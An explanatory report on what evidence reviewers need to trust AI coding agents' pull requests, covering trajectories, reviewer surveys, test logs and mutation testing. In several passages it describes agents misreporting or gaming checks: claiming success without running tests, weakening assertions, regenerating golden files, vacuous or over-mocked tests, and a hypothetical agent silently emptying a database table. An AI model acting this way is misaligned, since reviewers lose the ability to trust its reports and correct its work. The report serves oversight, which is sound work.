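# Inspectable work from AI coding agents: what evidence reviewers need and how far it supports trust

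## What can a reviewer see of a coding agent's work?

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop until it judges a software task finished. Well-known agents include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot agent, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules. A developer can type a request in ordinary language, do something else, and come back to a finished change to the code. Before the change becomes part of the software, a reviewer has to decide whether to accept it. The reviewer usually did not watch the agent work and can judge only from what the run left behind.

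In an invented example, an online shop's cart holds two items at $10 each, with a coupon for 10% off, so the total is $18. The customer raises the quantity to three. The total should now be $27, but the page shows $28. The code calculated the discount only once, when the customer entered the coupon, and it still subtracts that $2 from the new subtotal of $30. The shop's developer asks an agent to fix this. A few minutes later, the agent reports that it has fixed the discount and that all tests pass.

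### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so ordinary software around it, called the harness, opens files and runs programs for it. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints the complete 18-line loop of a small research agent called Ark. On each turn, the harness sends the model the task and what has happened so far. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. The harness runs the tool on the local machine, stores the output, and begins the next turn. The loop stops when the model requests an action called "finish" or after a fixed number of turns.

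For the cart, a run might go like this:

1. The model asks to search the code for the word "discount". The harness runs the search and returns the matching lines.
2. The model asks to read the file that handles the cart. The harness returns its contents, including the line that stores the $2.
3. The model asks for an edit that recalculates the discount when the quantity changes. The harness writes the edit to disk.
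4. The model asks to run the shop's tests. The harness runs them and returns the output, which contains one failure.
5. The model asks for a second edit and another test run. This time the output contains no failures.
6. The model writes a closing message and requests no further tool. The harness stops.

The big products are more elaborate, but most have the same core, a plain alternation of action and result. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, found it in nine of them. Claude Code and Codex add a layer in which one agent coordinates others. Since about June 2026, developers have also been writing outer loops that prompt an agent, check its result and start it again without a person writing each instruction, so a single proposed change may come from several runs.

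The harness carries out every command, so it can keep an exact log. The log of one run is called its trajectory, and it records what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. A run usually ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, and that last reply reports the outcome. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes this convention for both coding agents and robots. It doesn't require a check first, so the final report is not as well supported as the log. If the model had skipped steps 4 and 5 in the cart run and written the same closing message, the harness would still have stopped.

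### What arrives and what stays behind

The agent's work normally reaches the reviewer as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into a project, with a place for discussion. Its centre is the diff, the list of lines added, removed or changed. For the cart it could be as short as this, where the plus sign marks the new line:

```
 def set_quantity(cart, n):
     cart.quantity = n
+    cart.discount = cart.subtotal() * cart.coupon_rate
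```

A reviewer sees the diff and, above it, a description that the agent usually writes itself. Many projects also have continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests each proposed change on a machine the change's author does not normally control, and reports whether it passed. The reviewer may also see a link to the issue, the original bug report.

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) gives a real example of the usual process. A developer assigned an issue to the Copilot agent, which wrote a patch and opened a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer commented, and the agent made a further change and replied. The reviewer may never see the agent's run. According to *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026), conventional review shows reviewers only the diff and the agent's own description.

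Sometimes a reviewer can't even tell that an agent did the work. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from dedicated bot accounts, but *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) notes that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. The reviewer then sees only the developer's name, unless the agent or the developer adds a note that an agent was used.

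Most of what a coding agent does is recorded in its trajectory but not in the diff. Estes and colleagues list what a reviewer could extract from the trajectory: files the agent read but did not change, search results it never opened, edits it reverted, checks it ran after its last edit, and whether it altered a check between runs. A reviewer who saw only the diff for the cart fix would not learn that the first attempt failed a test, or how the agent responded.

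Commands can also have effects outside the code. Suppose that while testing, the agent emptied the table of saved carts in the shop's development database. The diff would not show this, because the command changed no code. The new line recalculates the discount only when someone changes the quantity, so a cart saved before the fix with three items and the old $2 discount would still show $28. With the saved carts gone, nobody testing on that database would see the problem. A reviewer who knew the table had been emptied would have a reason to ask about old carts.

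Raw trajectories are often too long to read during a review, which is a practical reason to leave them out. A thin pull request does not prove that the work was careless. Dautovi and Wu (2026), who built a tool that looks for evidence of testing in pull requests, caution in *VeeReview* that a check missing from the pull request may have taken place somewhere else. A reviewer cannot tell a run with good checks from a run with none if neither left a trace where reviewers look.

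### Claims and records

A reviewer can see claims, which are the agent's statements about what happened, and records, which the harness or another system captured as it happened. "All tests pass" in a description is a claim. The test output that the harness stored is a record, and so is the CI result. The diff is also a record, because version-control software computes it by comparing the old and new files, independently of the description.

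A trajectory contains both records of what the agent did and claims by the agent. It stores the output of each command alongside the model's own remarks on why it made an edit, and those remarks are claims just as they would be in a pull request. Estes and colleagues therefore want any summary for reviewers to label the agent's reasoning as its explanation and to cite the recorded step behind every item.

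A record can show that a test ran and passed, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the test exercised the code change. If none of the shop's tests alters the quantity after applying a coupon, they would all have passed with the bug in place.

### From asking the author to attaching evidence

For most of the history of code review, reviewers managed without a log of how the author had worked. They knew the author or could at least write back. Estes and colleagues observe that reviewers get much of the information they need from human authors by asking. A reviewer might ask why the author stored the discount at all, or whether they tried the code with an old cart, and the author would normally remember. Some agents will respond to a comment, as Copilot did in the example from Li and colleagues, but not every agent in their dataset could, and an agent's answer about its own work is another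 claim that needs checking.

In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) argues that review used to work by luck because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, and the team learned how its system fitted together by reading one another's diffs. An agent can now write a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

In 2025, companies that sell coding agents began attaching evidence to finished tasks. In May, OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) announced an agent whose closing report cites terminal logs and test output. Google's Antigravity followed in November with plans, screenshots and recordings that Google calls artifacts. OpenAI still told users to review all the code themselves. Its published instructions for the model put the citations in the closing report and keep them out of the pull request's message, so the developer who set the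 task could follow them but a colleague who opened only the pull request could not.

Evidence of this kind does not by itself show that people can soon stop checking, because an agent's autonomy is separate from people's trust in it. Autonomy is how much an agent may do without a person's approval. It depends on settings and rules, such as whether the harness pauses before running a command or whether the project lets an agent merge its own change. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the agent's work without checking it, and it may or may not match how reliable that work is. The shop's developer might give an agent a lot of autonomy but little trust, letting it run freely on a throwaway copy of the code because she intends to read every line afterwards. Osmani cites measurements by Faros AI, which sells products in this market, in which pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3%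 as teams took up AI. He writes that nobody had decided to stop reviewing, but reviewers could not keep pace. In effect, those agents gained autonomy without anyone having grounds to trust them more.

### How common agent-authored pull requests are

GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, has the broadest data on coding agents' work. Its annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), covers the year to 30 September 2026. More than 40% of the pull requests opened that September began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. The percentage is a minimum, because GitHub counts only agents it can detect. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) puts the number of agent-started pull requests that month at 110 million, about six times the March figure, and adds that such counts don't measure the quality of the software. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding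 agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that about 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, against 79% of the rest, which can mean more for the reviewer to read.

Outsiders can see only public projects and only agents that leave a visible mark, and they report lower figures. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found agent marks on 30.1% of public pull requests across 32 programming languages in October, but on only 17.8% of a sample of 1,990 recent ones in late November. Part of the gap from GitHub's figure must come from unmarked work, since Codex leaves no public trace when a developer runs it from the command line.

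Research on what happens to these pull requests usually uses AIDev, a dataset that Li and colleagues assembled. Their version holds 932,791 agent-authored pull requests from 116,211 repositories (a repository is a project's store of code), up to 1 August 2025. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses an expanded release, downloaded in August 2026. The curated part of that release has 71,677 pull requests from 6,673 repositories, dating from December 2024 to October 2025. The last column below gives the share with a "Co-Authored-By" line, which names a further author in the change history.

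| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | With co-author line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 35,521 | 82.9% | 1.2% |
| Copilot | 23,496 | 50.8% | 89.8% |
| Devin | 6,172 | 55.1% | 95.7% |
| Cursor | 4,059 | 52.4% | 84.6% |
| Claude Code | 1,942 | 65.4% | 78.4% |
| Google Jules | 487 | 58.1% | 3.3% |
| All | 71,677 | 67.6% | 45.2% |

Averages over this dataset can mislead because half the data comes from Codex, which has a high merge rate and hardly ever adds the co-author line. Across all agents, pull requests with the line were merged 55.6% of the time and those without it 77.5%. When Yu and colleagues removed Codex, pull requests with the line had the higher merge rate, by 23.7 percentage points. The mix of agents has also shifted since. Claude Code supplies under 3% of this dataset but nearly all the marked pull requests in Amplifying's November sample. Findings from AIDev about "agents" largely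 reflect Codex and Copilot in 2025.

Many of these changes get little scrutiny from a second person. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found a formal review on 24.2% of the 33,596 pull requests in the smaller curated set from the original AIDev. Amplifying found that 56% of 268 agent pull requests merged in more substantial public projects in August 2026 or just before had no human reviewer other than the author. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese et al., 2026) compared 18,375 agent-supported pull requests with 95,759 human ones in 391 Java repositories. The agent-supported ones were larger (a median of 93 changed lines of Java against 52) but merged faster (a median of 0.6 hours against 9.7). Amplifying interprets very short merge times as usually a sign of automatic merging, in which case there was often no reviewer.

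## What do reviewers want to know before they approve a change?

A reviewer of the cart fix needs to know more than whether the new line is correct. They may also wonder whether there was a better way to do it, or who will repair it if it breaks. Researchers catalogued such questions years before coding agents existed, and their catalogue still covers most of what reviewers ask about an agent's work.

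### Seven needs from human code review

Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018), in *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, studied 900 discussions from three large open-source projects: OpenStack, Android and Qt. Each discussion began with a reviewer's question. The researchers sorted the questions into groups, without fixing the groups in advance, and ended up with seven kinds of information that reviewers needed. A reviewer of the cart fix might need any of them:

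1. Suitability of an alternative solution: would another approach work as well or better? The code could calculate the discount each time it shows the total, and never store it.
2. Correct understanding: has the reviewer read the change correctly? "So the discount now changes whenever the quantity does?"
3. Rationale: why does the project need this change, or why did the author do it this way?
4. Code context: how does the surrounding code work? The reviewer may ask what else in the shop uses the stored discount.
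5. Necessity: could the author simplify this part or leave it out? Perhaps another function already recalculates the discount.
6. Specialized expertise: who knows enough to help? The reviewer may want a colleague who understands how discounts affect sales tax.
7. Splittable: should part of the change go into a separate pull request? If the author also tidied up the shipping code, the reviewer may prefer to look at that on its own.

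Reviewers asked about alternatives by far the most often, followed by questions about understanding and rationale. They asked least often about splitting a change, but interviewed developers considered splitting very important and said they seldom received large changes.

These counts include only what reviewers had to ask for, not everything they needed. A reviewer who can see a passing CI run has no reason to ask about it, which may be why test results are not among the seven. The questions also depend on the setting. Three software-quality consultants told the researchers that questions about understanding were uncommon in their reviews because they could walk over to the colleague who had written the code. In the open-source projects, for most kinds of question, half got a first reply within about seven hours, but about 18% of the discussions had no answer.

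### Four more needs for agents' work

Estes and colleagues kept the seven needs and added four that recur in studies of AI-written code:

8. Verification evidence: which checks ran, and what was the outcome?
9. Impact and completeness: what else could the change affect, and does it cover everything in the request? Carts saved before the fix belong here.
10. Agreement between description and code: does the pull request do what its description claims?
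11. Provenance: which agent and model produced the change, and from what instructions?

Provenance is the only one of these needs that is really new with AI agents. Reviewers of human-written code also wanted test results, and one developer interviewed by Pascarella and colleagues had seen change descriptions that had nothing in common with the code.

According to Estes and colleagues, studies of AI-written code show that five of the eleven needs have become harder to meet. Necessity and splitting matter more because reviewers often reject agents' pull requests as unwanted or too large. Verification evidence is less reassuring because a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong. Agents sometimes describe changes that are missing from the code. The fifth need is provenance. The agent's own description is a poor source of information about all five.

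### What a trajectory can supply

Estes and colleagues also rated how well a trajectory could meet each need. "Directly" means the log contains the information itself, and "partly" means it contains signs the reviewer has to interpret. The table applies their ratings to the six-step cart run described earlier.

| Need | In the trajectory? | What the cart run would show |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative solution | Partly | The agent made a second edit after a test failed. If it never tried calculating the discount on display, the log has nothing about that idea. |
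| Correct understanding | Partly | The model's remarks on what each edit does. |
| Rationale | Partly | The model's remarks on why it made each edit. |
| Code context | Partly | The agent read the cart file. Its search may also have found a line in the receipt code that it never opened. |
| Necessity | Partly | The agent never saw the wrong total of $28 before its first edit. |
| Specialized expertise | Not at all | Nothing about who understands sales tax. |
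| Splittable | Partly | Both edits served the same request. |
| Verification evidence | Partly | The tests ran after the last edit and none failed. The reviewer still has to find out whether any of them changes the quantity in a discounted cart. |
| Impact and completeness | Partly | The agent searched for "discount" but not for other code that calls `set_quantity`. |
| Agreement between description and code | Partly | The last test run supports "all tests pass". No recorded step establishes that the discount is fixed. |
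| Provenance | Directly | The agent, the model and the developer's request. |

Some of the most useful entries concern things the agent did not do. In the cart run, it went straight from the developer's request to the code, so the log has no record of the page showing $28. A reviewer who noticed this gap, which the diff would not reveal, could ask for a demonstration of the bug or try to reproduce it themselves.

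The log is weaker on what reviewers ask about most. For understanding and rationale, it contains only the model's own claims, and it covers only the alternatives the agent happened to try. The ratings are also the researchers' own judgement, based on earlier studies. The researchers propose condensing trajectories into short summaries for reviewers but have not yet tested whether these help.

### How authorship changes what reviewers accept

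A reviewer may have a piece of information and still not accept it as a reason to approve a change. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners from 31 countries what they would accept. They recruited the participants through open-source projects and LinkedIn, and almost half of the participants had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests.

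The survey used a paired design, in which each person answered matching questions about pull requests by human developers and pull requests generated mainly by AI. The differences therefore can't come from one group of respondents being more cautious than another.

Before looking closely at the code, 64.9% of developers trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human-authored ones. Just over half (52.7%) had high or very high initial trust in human work, compared with 15.5% for AI work. The typical drop was one step on the trust scale, and more experienced developers did not clearly differ from the rest.

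Reviewers also based their trust in human and AI work on different things. For human work, 77.9% considered the author's track record. For AI work, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, and only 32.3% considered the tool's reputation.

Rahman and colleagues then asked what most often convinces a reviewer that they have checked enough to approve a change, and what the reviewer would do if one part was probably fine but there was no time to verify it. The table gives the main answers.

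| Reviewer's answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to approve: tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Enough to approve: own reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Enough to approve: an explanation from the author or prompter, or in the description | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| If uncertain: block until resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| If uncertain: ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
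| If uncertain: approve and note the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

All of these shifts except the one for explanations were too large to attribute to chance. In the cart example, the uncertain part might be the old saved carts. Reviewers would most often ask for evidence about those carts if a colleague had written the fix, but if an agent had written it, they would most often hold up the change until someone had resolved the uncertainty.

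In response to an open-ended question, 158 of 225 respondents said AI work was harder to approve and explained why. The most common reason, given in 40.5% of those answers, was that the AI lacks knowledge of the project, such as its business rules and past decisions. Another 15.8% mentioned weak or misleading tests and explanations.

### Why reviewers run tests more but rely on them less

When checking complicated logic, 65.0% of respondents said they run or inspect tests for AI work, compared with 52.1% for human work. Far fewer treated tests as their main reason to approve AI work. These results are compatible because respondents could choose any number of checking methods in the first question but only one main reason for approval in the second. Someone who runs the tests and then thinks through the difficult cases could choose tests for the first question and their own reasoning for the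 second.

Reviewers can run a test to find out what the code does, but to approve a change because the test passed, they must also believe that the test checks the right thing. An agent that has misunderstood the task can repeat its mistake in the test.

If the shop had meant the coupon to cover only the first two items, the $28 total would have been correct. An agent that didn't know this rule could still change the total to $27 and add a passing test for it. A reviewer who knows the rule could catch the mistake by working through the example, but not by rerunning the test.

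The survey by Rahman and colleagues shows that reviewers are less willing to treat tests as conclusive when AI wrote them. Rahman and colleagues point out that it does not show these tests to be less reliable than others. Some reviewers also rewrite part of the logic themselves as a check, which 20.5% said they do for AI work and 11.1% for human work.

The respondents also ranked eight review activities by the time they spend on each. Running the code ranked higher for AI work, and reading the description to understand the author's intent ranked lower. The rankings don't show whether reviews of AI work take longer overall.

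### Someone who can answer for the evidence

Rahman and colleagues interpret these answers as a problem of "evidence ownership", meaning that reviewers want evidence they can trace to the behaviour in question and to a person who can answer for it. That person is normally the colleague who wrote the change. If an agent wrote it, the person may be the developer who gave the instructions, but that developer may not understand the code.

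Weak or missing tests would make nearly half the respondents pause a review, whether a human or an AI had written the code. Unclear ownership would make 14.6% pause when reviewing human work and 29.3% when reviewing AI work.

The same concern affected what they wanted to receive with a pull request. They were supposed to choose the two most useful items, though the survey software let them choose more. The most common choice for both kinds of work was a clear statement of intent and constraints, chosen by 70.3% for human work and 47.7% for AI work. A minimal reproduction of the problem, or a test written first, was second for both, at 45.2% and 37.7%. The largest increase was for a summary of which parts the AI had generated and which a person had edited, from 11.7% for human work to 35.6% for AI work.

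Demand for a statement that "I can explain and maintain this change" rose from 16.3% to 33.9%. Demand for a named maintenance owner hardly changed (13.8% and 12.6%), so respondents seemed to want more than a name. Pull requests from Codex and Claude Code already carry a developer's name, but that developer may never have read the change.

For the cart, the developer could write that she applied the coupon, raised the quantity to three and saw $27, but has not tried a cart saved before the fix. The reviewer would then know what she checked, what remains untested and whom to ask, none of which a "written by AI" label would provide.

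Her statement would still be a claim, and a careless developer could paste the same words into every pull request. The reviewer can partly test the statement by asking a follow-up question, because someone who has not looked at the code will struggle to answer. Rahman and colleagues derived the idea from what reviewers said they wanted, but did not test whether it leads to better decisions.

### Stated preferences and their limits

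The survey recorded what people say they do, and they may be less strict when busy. In Amplifying's sample of merged agent pull requests, more than half had no human reviewer besides the author. That sample covers different people and projects, but it is a reason to treat the survey answers with caution.

The design may also have exaggerated the contrast. People saw each question about human work first, with the matching question about AI on the same page, which could have encouraged them to give different answers. They may also have pictured a small change by a trusted colleague and a sprawling one by an agent. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues cite, labelling a code revision as AI-written had no clear effect on whether developers accepted it.

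Online surveys of developers now also risk collecting answers written by language models. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) threw out 54 of the 97 responses to their survey because a language model appeared to have written them. Rahman and colleagues did not specifically check for this, but they read all the written comments and offered no payment that might attract fake answers.

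Over a third of respondents (35.2%) trusted AI work as much as human work or more, and about half gave the same main reason for approving AI-authored changes as for approving human-authored ones. Rahman and colleagues warn that requiring extra checks on every AI-authored change, regardless of the evidence provided with it, could waste reviewers' time and hold back well-tested work.

### Evidence in proportion to risk

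Reviewers can save effort by asking for more evidence only where a mistake would do more harm. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommends a similar approach to checking the software that manufacturers use in production, with more rigour where the risk calls for it.

It can be hard to see which parts of an agent's change are risky. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues held workshops with 17 practitioners and concluded that the central problem in reviewing AI-written changes is "trust calibration", which they define as the ability to match review effort to the risk of each part of a change when the reviewer can't question the author. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), a summary by the toolmaker that took part in the study, gives the example of some login code that is easy for a model and a database change that is difficult for it.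 The reviewer can't tell from how the code reads which part was difficult, so a careful reviewer has to read every line.

The practitioners suggested marking the riskier files and lines, such as those that developers have rarely changed. In a follow-up survey of 43 developers, 63% expected a tool with such features to reduce their review effort. The respondents had seen only an animated demonstration, so this is a sign of interest, not evidence that the tool works.

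The kind of evidence should also suit the change. Dautovi and Wu match unit tests to changes in logic, and integration tests to changes in how pieces of code connect. A unit test exercises one small piece of code, while an integration test exercises several together. A unit test of `set_quantity` suits the cart fix. If the agent had changed how the cart sends its total to the payment provider, the reviewer would want a test that includes that connection.

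The web-hosting company Vercel uses risk to decide which changes need a human reviewer. Its *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes an automatic classifier that labels each pull request as high or low risk. A person always reviews changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure, while changes to areas such as styling, documentation or tests may merge without human review.

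Tests may not belong on the low-risk list. An agent that loosens a test in one pull request weakens the evidence for every later change that depends on that test. The classifier also rates a change "low" when it detects no sign of risk in the code, but some risks, such as the old saved carts, are not visible there.

A reviewer probably needs only the one-word diff and a successful build to approve a correction from "chekout" to "checkout" on a button, and perhaps a screenshot if the longer word might not fit. *Review Proof Not Just Code*, a short practice note for people working with agents, recommends "the smallest trustworthy evidence" and advises against asking for heavyweight evidence for tiny changes. Reading the agent's full trajectory would take longer than fixing the button again if the correction were wrong.

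A script that recalculates the discount in every saved cart would be much riskier, even if it were only a few lines long, because a mistake could change the prices that thousands of customers see. Rahman and colleagues include data migration (converting stored data) among the changes that may need explicit assumptions, measurements or review by someone who knows the area. Before approving the script, a reviewer could ask for the coupon rule in writing and the results of a trial on a copy of the database, including how many carts changed and some totals before and after. They would also want a tested way to restore the old values, and someone available during the run who understands the script.

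## What do test results and terminal logs prove?

Suppose the terminal log from the cart fix contains the line "42 passed". Even if the log is genuine, this line shows only that 42 tests passed at some point during the run. To use it as evidence, a reviewer needs to know which tests ran, on which version of the code, and whether any of them would have failed if the discount were still wrong.

### What a log entry must contain

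A terminal log records the commands an agent ran and what they printed. When a program ends, it also returns an exit code, a number that is normally zero for success. The table lists what an entry about a test run should contain and how the cart log could mislead a reviewer if one part were missing.

| Part of the entry | How the cart log could mislead without it |
|---|---|
| Exact command | The agent may have run only the shipping tests, which never load the cart code. |
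| Code version | The tests may have passed on another branch, or with edits that the agent left out of the pull request. |
| Environment | A test that checks every saved cart will pass if the agent's test database has no saved carts. |
| Full output | An excerpt with "42 passed" may leave out "3 skipped", and those three may be the coupon tests. |
| Exit code | The output may show only passing tests because the program crashed before it reached the coupon tests. |
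| Position in the run | The agent may have edited `set_quantity` again after the tests passed. |

A complete entry for the cart could be quite short, with the full output stored behind it:

```
code version   commit 4f1c2ab, no uncommitted changes
environment    Ubuntu 24.04, Python 3.12, 3 saved carts in test database
command        pytest
output         42 passed, 0 skipped
exit code      0
position       after the last edit
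```

An exit code doesn't always show whether tests passed. Agents often shorten long output with a command such as `pytest | tail -1`, which prints only the last line. Most shells then return the exit code of `tail`, which is zero even if tests failed. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* that a non-zero code may come from a failed test, a problem with the environment or another command in the same step.

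Some of what agents call tests cannot fail in the usual sense. Chen and colleagues examined test files from five models and found far more statements that print a value than assertions, which make a test fail if a condition is false. A script that prints the cart's total will print 28 and exit with code zero. Only someone who reads the output and knows the right total would notice that 28 is wrong.

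A reviewer can also run the recorded command again. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) did this for 2,945 patches (proposed code changes) that had solved their benchmark tasks. The researchers took the agent's own test command from the trajectory and ran it twice on the final code. The command had to pass both times and run the same nonzero number of tests, since a command that finds no tests checks nothing. For 450 patches (15%), it did not meet this standard, so a reviewer could not have relied on repeating the agent's check. This doesn't mean the patches were wrong, because a test might have depended on a file that was no longer there.

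### Linking claims to log lines

Few reviewers will search a long log for the one line that supports "all tests pass". OpenAI addressed this problem with the citations in Codex's closing reports when it launched the agent in May 2025. The format was set out in the system message, the standing instructions the model received with every task. Each terminal citation identified a block of output and a range of line numbers, and the cited lines had to be directly relevant to the words just before the citation. The model was supposed to cite terminal output for test results and files for code changes. In a safety document released the same day, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had also trained Codex to provide this kind of evidence.

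With such a citation, the cart's reviewer could go straight from the claim "all tests pass" to the log line "42 passed". They would still have to check the surrounding lines for the command that ran the tests, and the rest of the log for edits made after the test run.

Developers can put instructions for agents in a file called AGENTS.md. If that file listed checks, the system message required Codex to run all of them after finishing its changes, even changes to documentation. However, OpenAI also told users who were short on time that they could ask Codex to skip the tests, so a reviewer could not assume that Codex had run a final check.

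These instructions were for codex-1, the model behind Codex at launch, and may not match how the product reports its work now. A team using a current version would need to check whether its statements about tests still point to the test output.

### Tests that fail before the fix

Even a complete log entry doesn't show that the tests had anything to do with the bug. Here are two tests that an agent might add for the cart:

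```
def test_quantity_raised_after_coupon():
    cart = Cart(price=10, quantity=2)
    cart.apply_coupon(0.10)
    set_quantity(cart, 3)
    assert cart.total() == 27

def test_coupon_applied_last():
    cart = Cart(price=10, quantity=2)
    set_quantity(cart, 3)
    cart.apply_coupon(0.10)
    assert cart.total() == 27
```

They contain the same lines in a different order, and both pass on the fixed code. On the old code, they give different results:

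| Test | Old code | Fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity raised after coupon | $28, fails | $27, passes |
| Coupon applied last | $27, passes | $27, passes |

The old code calculated the discount when the customer entered the coupon. In the second test, the cart already has three items when the customer enters the coupon, so the discount is correct with or without the fix. The test may be worth keeping, but a pass is not evidence that the agent fixed anything.

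The first test is a fail-then-pass test, which means it fails on the old code and passes on the new code. To show this, the log must include runs of the unchanged test from before and after the fix. If the first run is missing, a reviewer can produce it by running the new test on the old code.

The first failure must also happen for the right reason. If the agent had misspelled `set_quantity` in the test, the test would fail on the old code without calculating a total. Correcting the spelling and the bug together would then look like a fail-then-pass result. The reviewer should therefore look for "28" in the first failure message. *ReProAgent* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests from bug reports and checks them in the same way. The agent must revise any new test that passes on the faulty code. If the test fails, a review step compares the failure with the bug report before accepting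 the test.

Writing the test first also helps the agent, because a failing test gives it something definite to fix. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that fail-then-pass tests kept agents from producing patches that looked right but were wrong. Such a test often doesn't exist when someone reports a bug, and agents with no fixed step for reproducing the bug may write a patch without trying to. Developers can ask for the test. The programmer Simon Willison starts many sessions by telling the agent to use "red/green TDD" (test-driven development), in which the agent writes a test, runs it to confirm that it fails, and then writes the code to make it pass. In *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built* (2026), Willison explains that he still doesn't trust a feature until he has seen it running.

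Many tests that agents submit would have passed before the change. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests in which agents claimed to make software faster. They selected 30 merged pull requests that changed at least one test and ran the tests on the old code. The tests ran in 28 cases, and in 17 of those they all passed.

This is partly expected, since slow code can still give correct answers and an ordinary test only checks the answers. But such tests can't support a claim about speed. In one case, the agent added a test requiring a function to finish within 100 milliseconds, when the old code already took only about 0.04 milliseconds. Of the 30 changes, 18 met the researchers' standard for improvement, three fell short of the claimed gain, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower.

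### Breaking the code on purpose

A fail-then-pass result shows that a test can detect one particular fault. Mutation testing extends the idea to many faults. A tool makes a small deliberate change to the code, such as deleting a line or replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the tests. The altered version is called a mutant, and the tests "kill" it if at least one of them fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

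For the new line in the cart fix, a tool might try these mutants:

| Change to the new line | Quantity raised after coupon | Coupon applied last |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the line | Fails | Passes |
| Replace `cart.coupon_rate` with `0.10` | Passes | Passes |
| Swap the two values being multiplied | Passes | Passes |

Deleting the line brings back the original bug, so only the fail-then-pass test kills the first mutant. The second mutant survives because both tests use a 10% coupon, so they miss that a customer with a 20% coupon would get half the discount they should after changing the quantity. A test with a 20% coupon would close this gap. The third mutant changes the order of multiplication, which doesn't affect the total, so it isn't a fault and no test could kill it.

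Teams more often measure line coverage, the share of the code's lines that run during the tests. It is easier to measure but is weaker evidence. Either cart test alone would give the new line full coverage, because both run it, but one of them still passes when the line is deleted. *MIST-RL* (2026) makes the same distinction between coverage, which shows that the tests reached a line, and a mutation score, which shows whether they could tell correct behaviour from a small error.

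*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) discusses several limits of mutation testing. Harmless mutants like the third one lower the score unfairly. Mutants are also not independent, so killing ten similar ones is weaker evidence than killing ten different ones. Some generated tests fail on correct code, so researchers need to remove those first. Tests can also score high when the expected answer is wrong, as $27 would be if the coupon covered only the first two items.

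### Existing, new and changed tests

A line such as "42 passed" can cover the project's existing tests, tests the agent wrote, and tests the agent changed during the run. Each kind supports different conclusions, so Estes and colleagues want run summaries to label each check as the project's own or the agent's.

Existing tests were written before the agent started work, so they don't reflect its misunderstandings. They are good evidence that the agent didn't break the old behaviour they check. They give little evidence that a new fix works, since the shop's tests all passed while the bug was there. Often they don't run the new code at all. *Testing with Coding Agents* cites a study by Dipongkor and colleagues of 4,882 agent-written pull requests, in which existing tests ran 61.5% of the added lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. Tests written by the agents increased this coverage in only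 35.9% of the Java and 22.5% of the Python pull requests that changed both code and tests.

Tests written by the agent are more likely to address the change, but they may repeat the agent's misunderstanding. They can also avoid testing the difficult part by replacing it with a mock, a common kind of stand-in that returns prepared answers. If the agent mocked the function that calculates the subtotal, the cart test would pass even if the real function no longer worked. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks, and warns that tests with mocks may be less effective at checking how real components interact.

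A changed test needs a closer look, because the change may correct the test or hide a failure. In the cart run, one test failed after the agent's first edit and none failed after the second. That result is reassuring if the second edit corrected the cart code, but if it changed `assert cart.total() == 27` to `assert cart.total() < 30`, the test would also pass with the faulty total of $28. The agent would be right to change an old test that expected $28 because someone had copied the faulty total into it. The reviewer can restore the original tests, run them on the new code and ask for a reason for each failure.

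Some projects store a program's expected output in "golden files" and compare it with what the program prints. If an agent regenerates these files, the program's current output becomes the expected output, so the test is almost certain to pass. Qi and colleagues found that when Codex adapted existing tests in its performance fixes, it mostly regenerated saved output. In one pull request, the only test change renamed instructions in six golden files. This confirmed that the program produced the new instructions, but nothing measured whether they were faster.

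Agents can also fail to update a test that needs changing. *Testing with Coding Agents* describes a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode repaired failing tests but did worst with tests that still passed without checking the updated behaviour. The researchers' explanation was that these agents act in response to failures.

### How good are agent-written tests?

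Agents can test existing code as thoroughly as people do. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared three agents' tests with human-written ones. The last column gives the share of "vacuous" tests, which still passed when a dummy version replaced the code they were supposed to check.

| Author of the tests | Mutation score | Vacuous tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 75.2% | 13.8% |
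| Cursor | 64.7% | 13.7% |
| Codex | 54.6% | 7.9% |
| Human | 56.6% | 13.6% |

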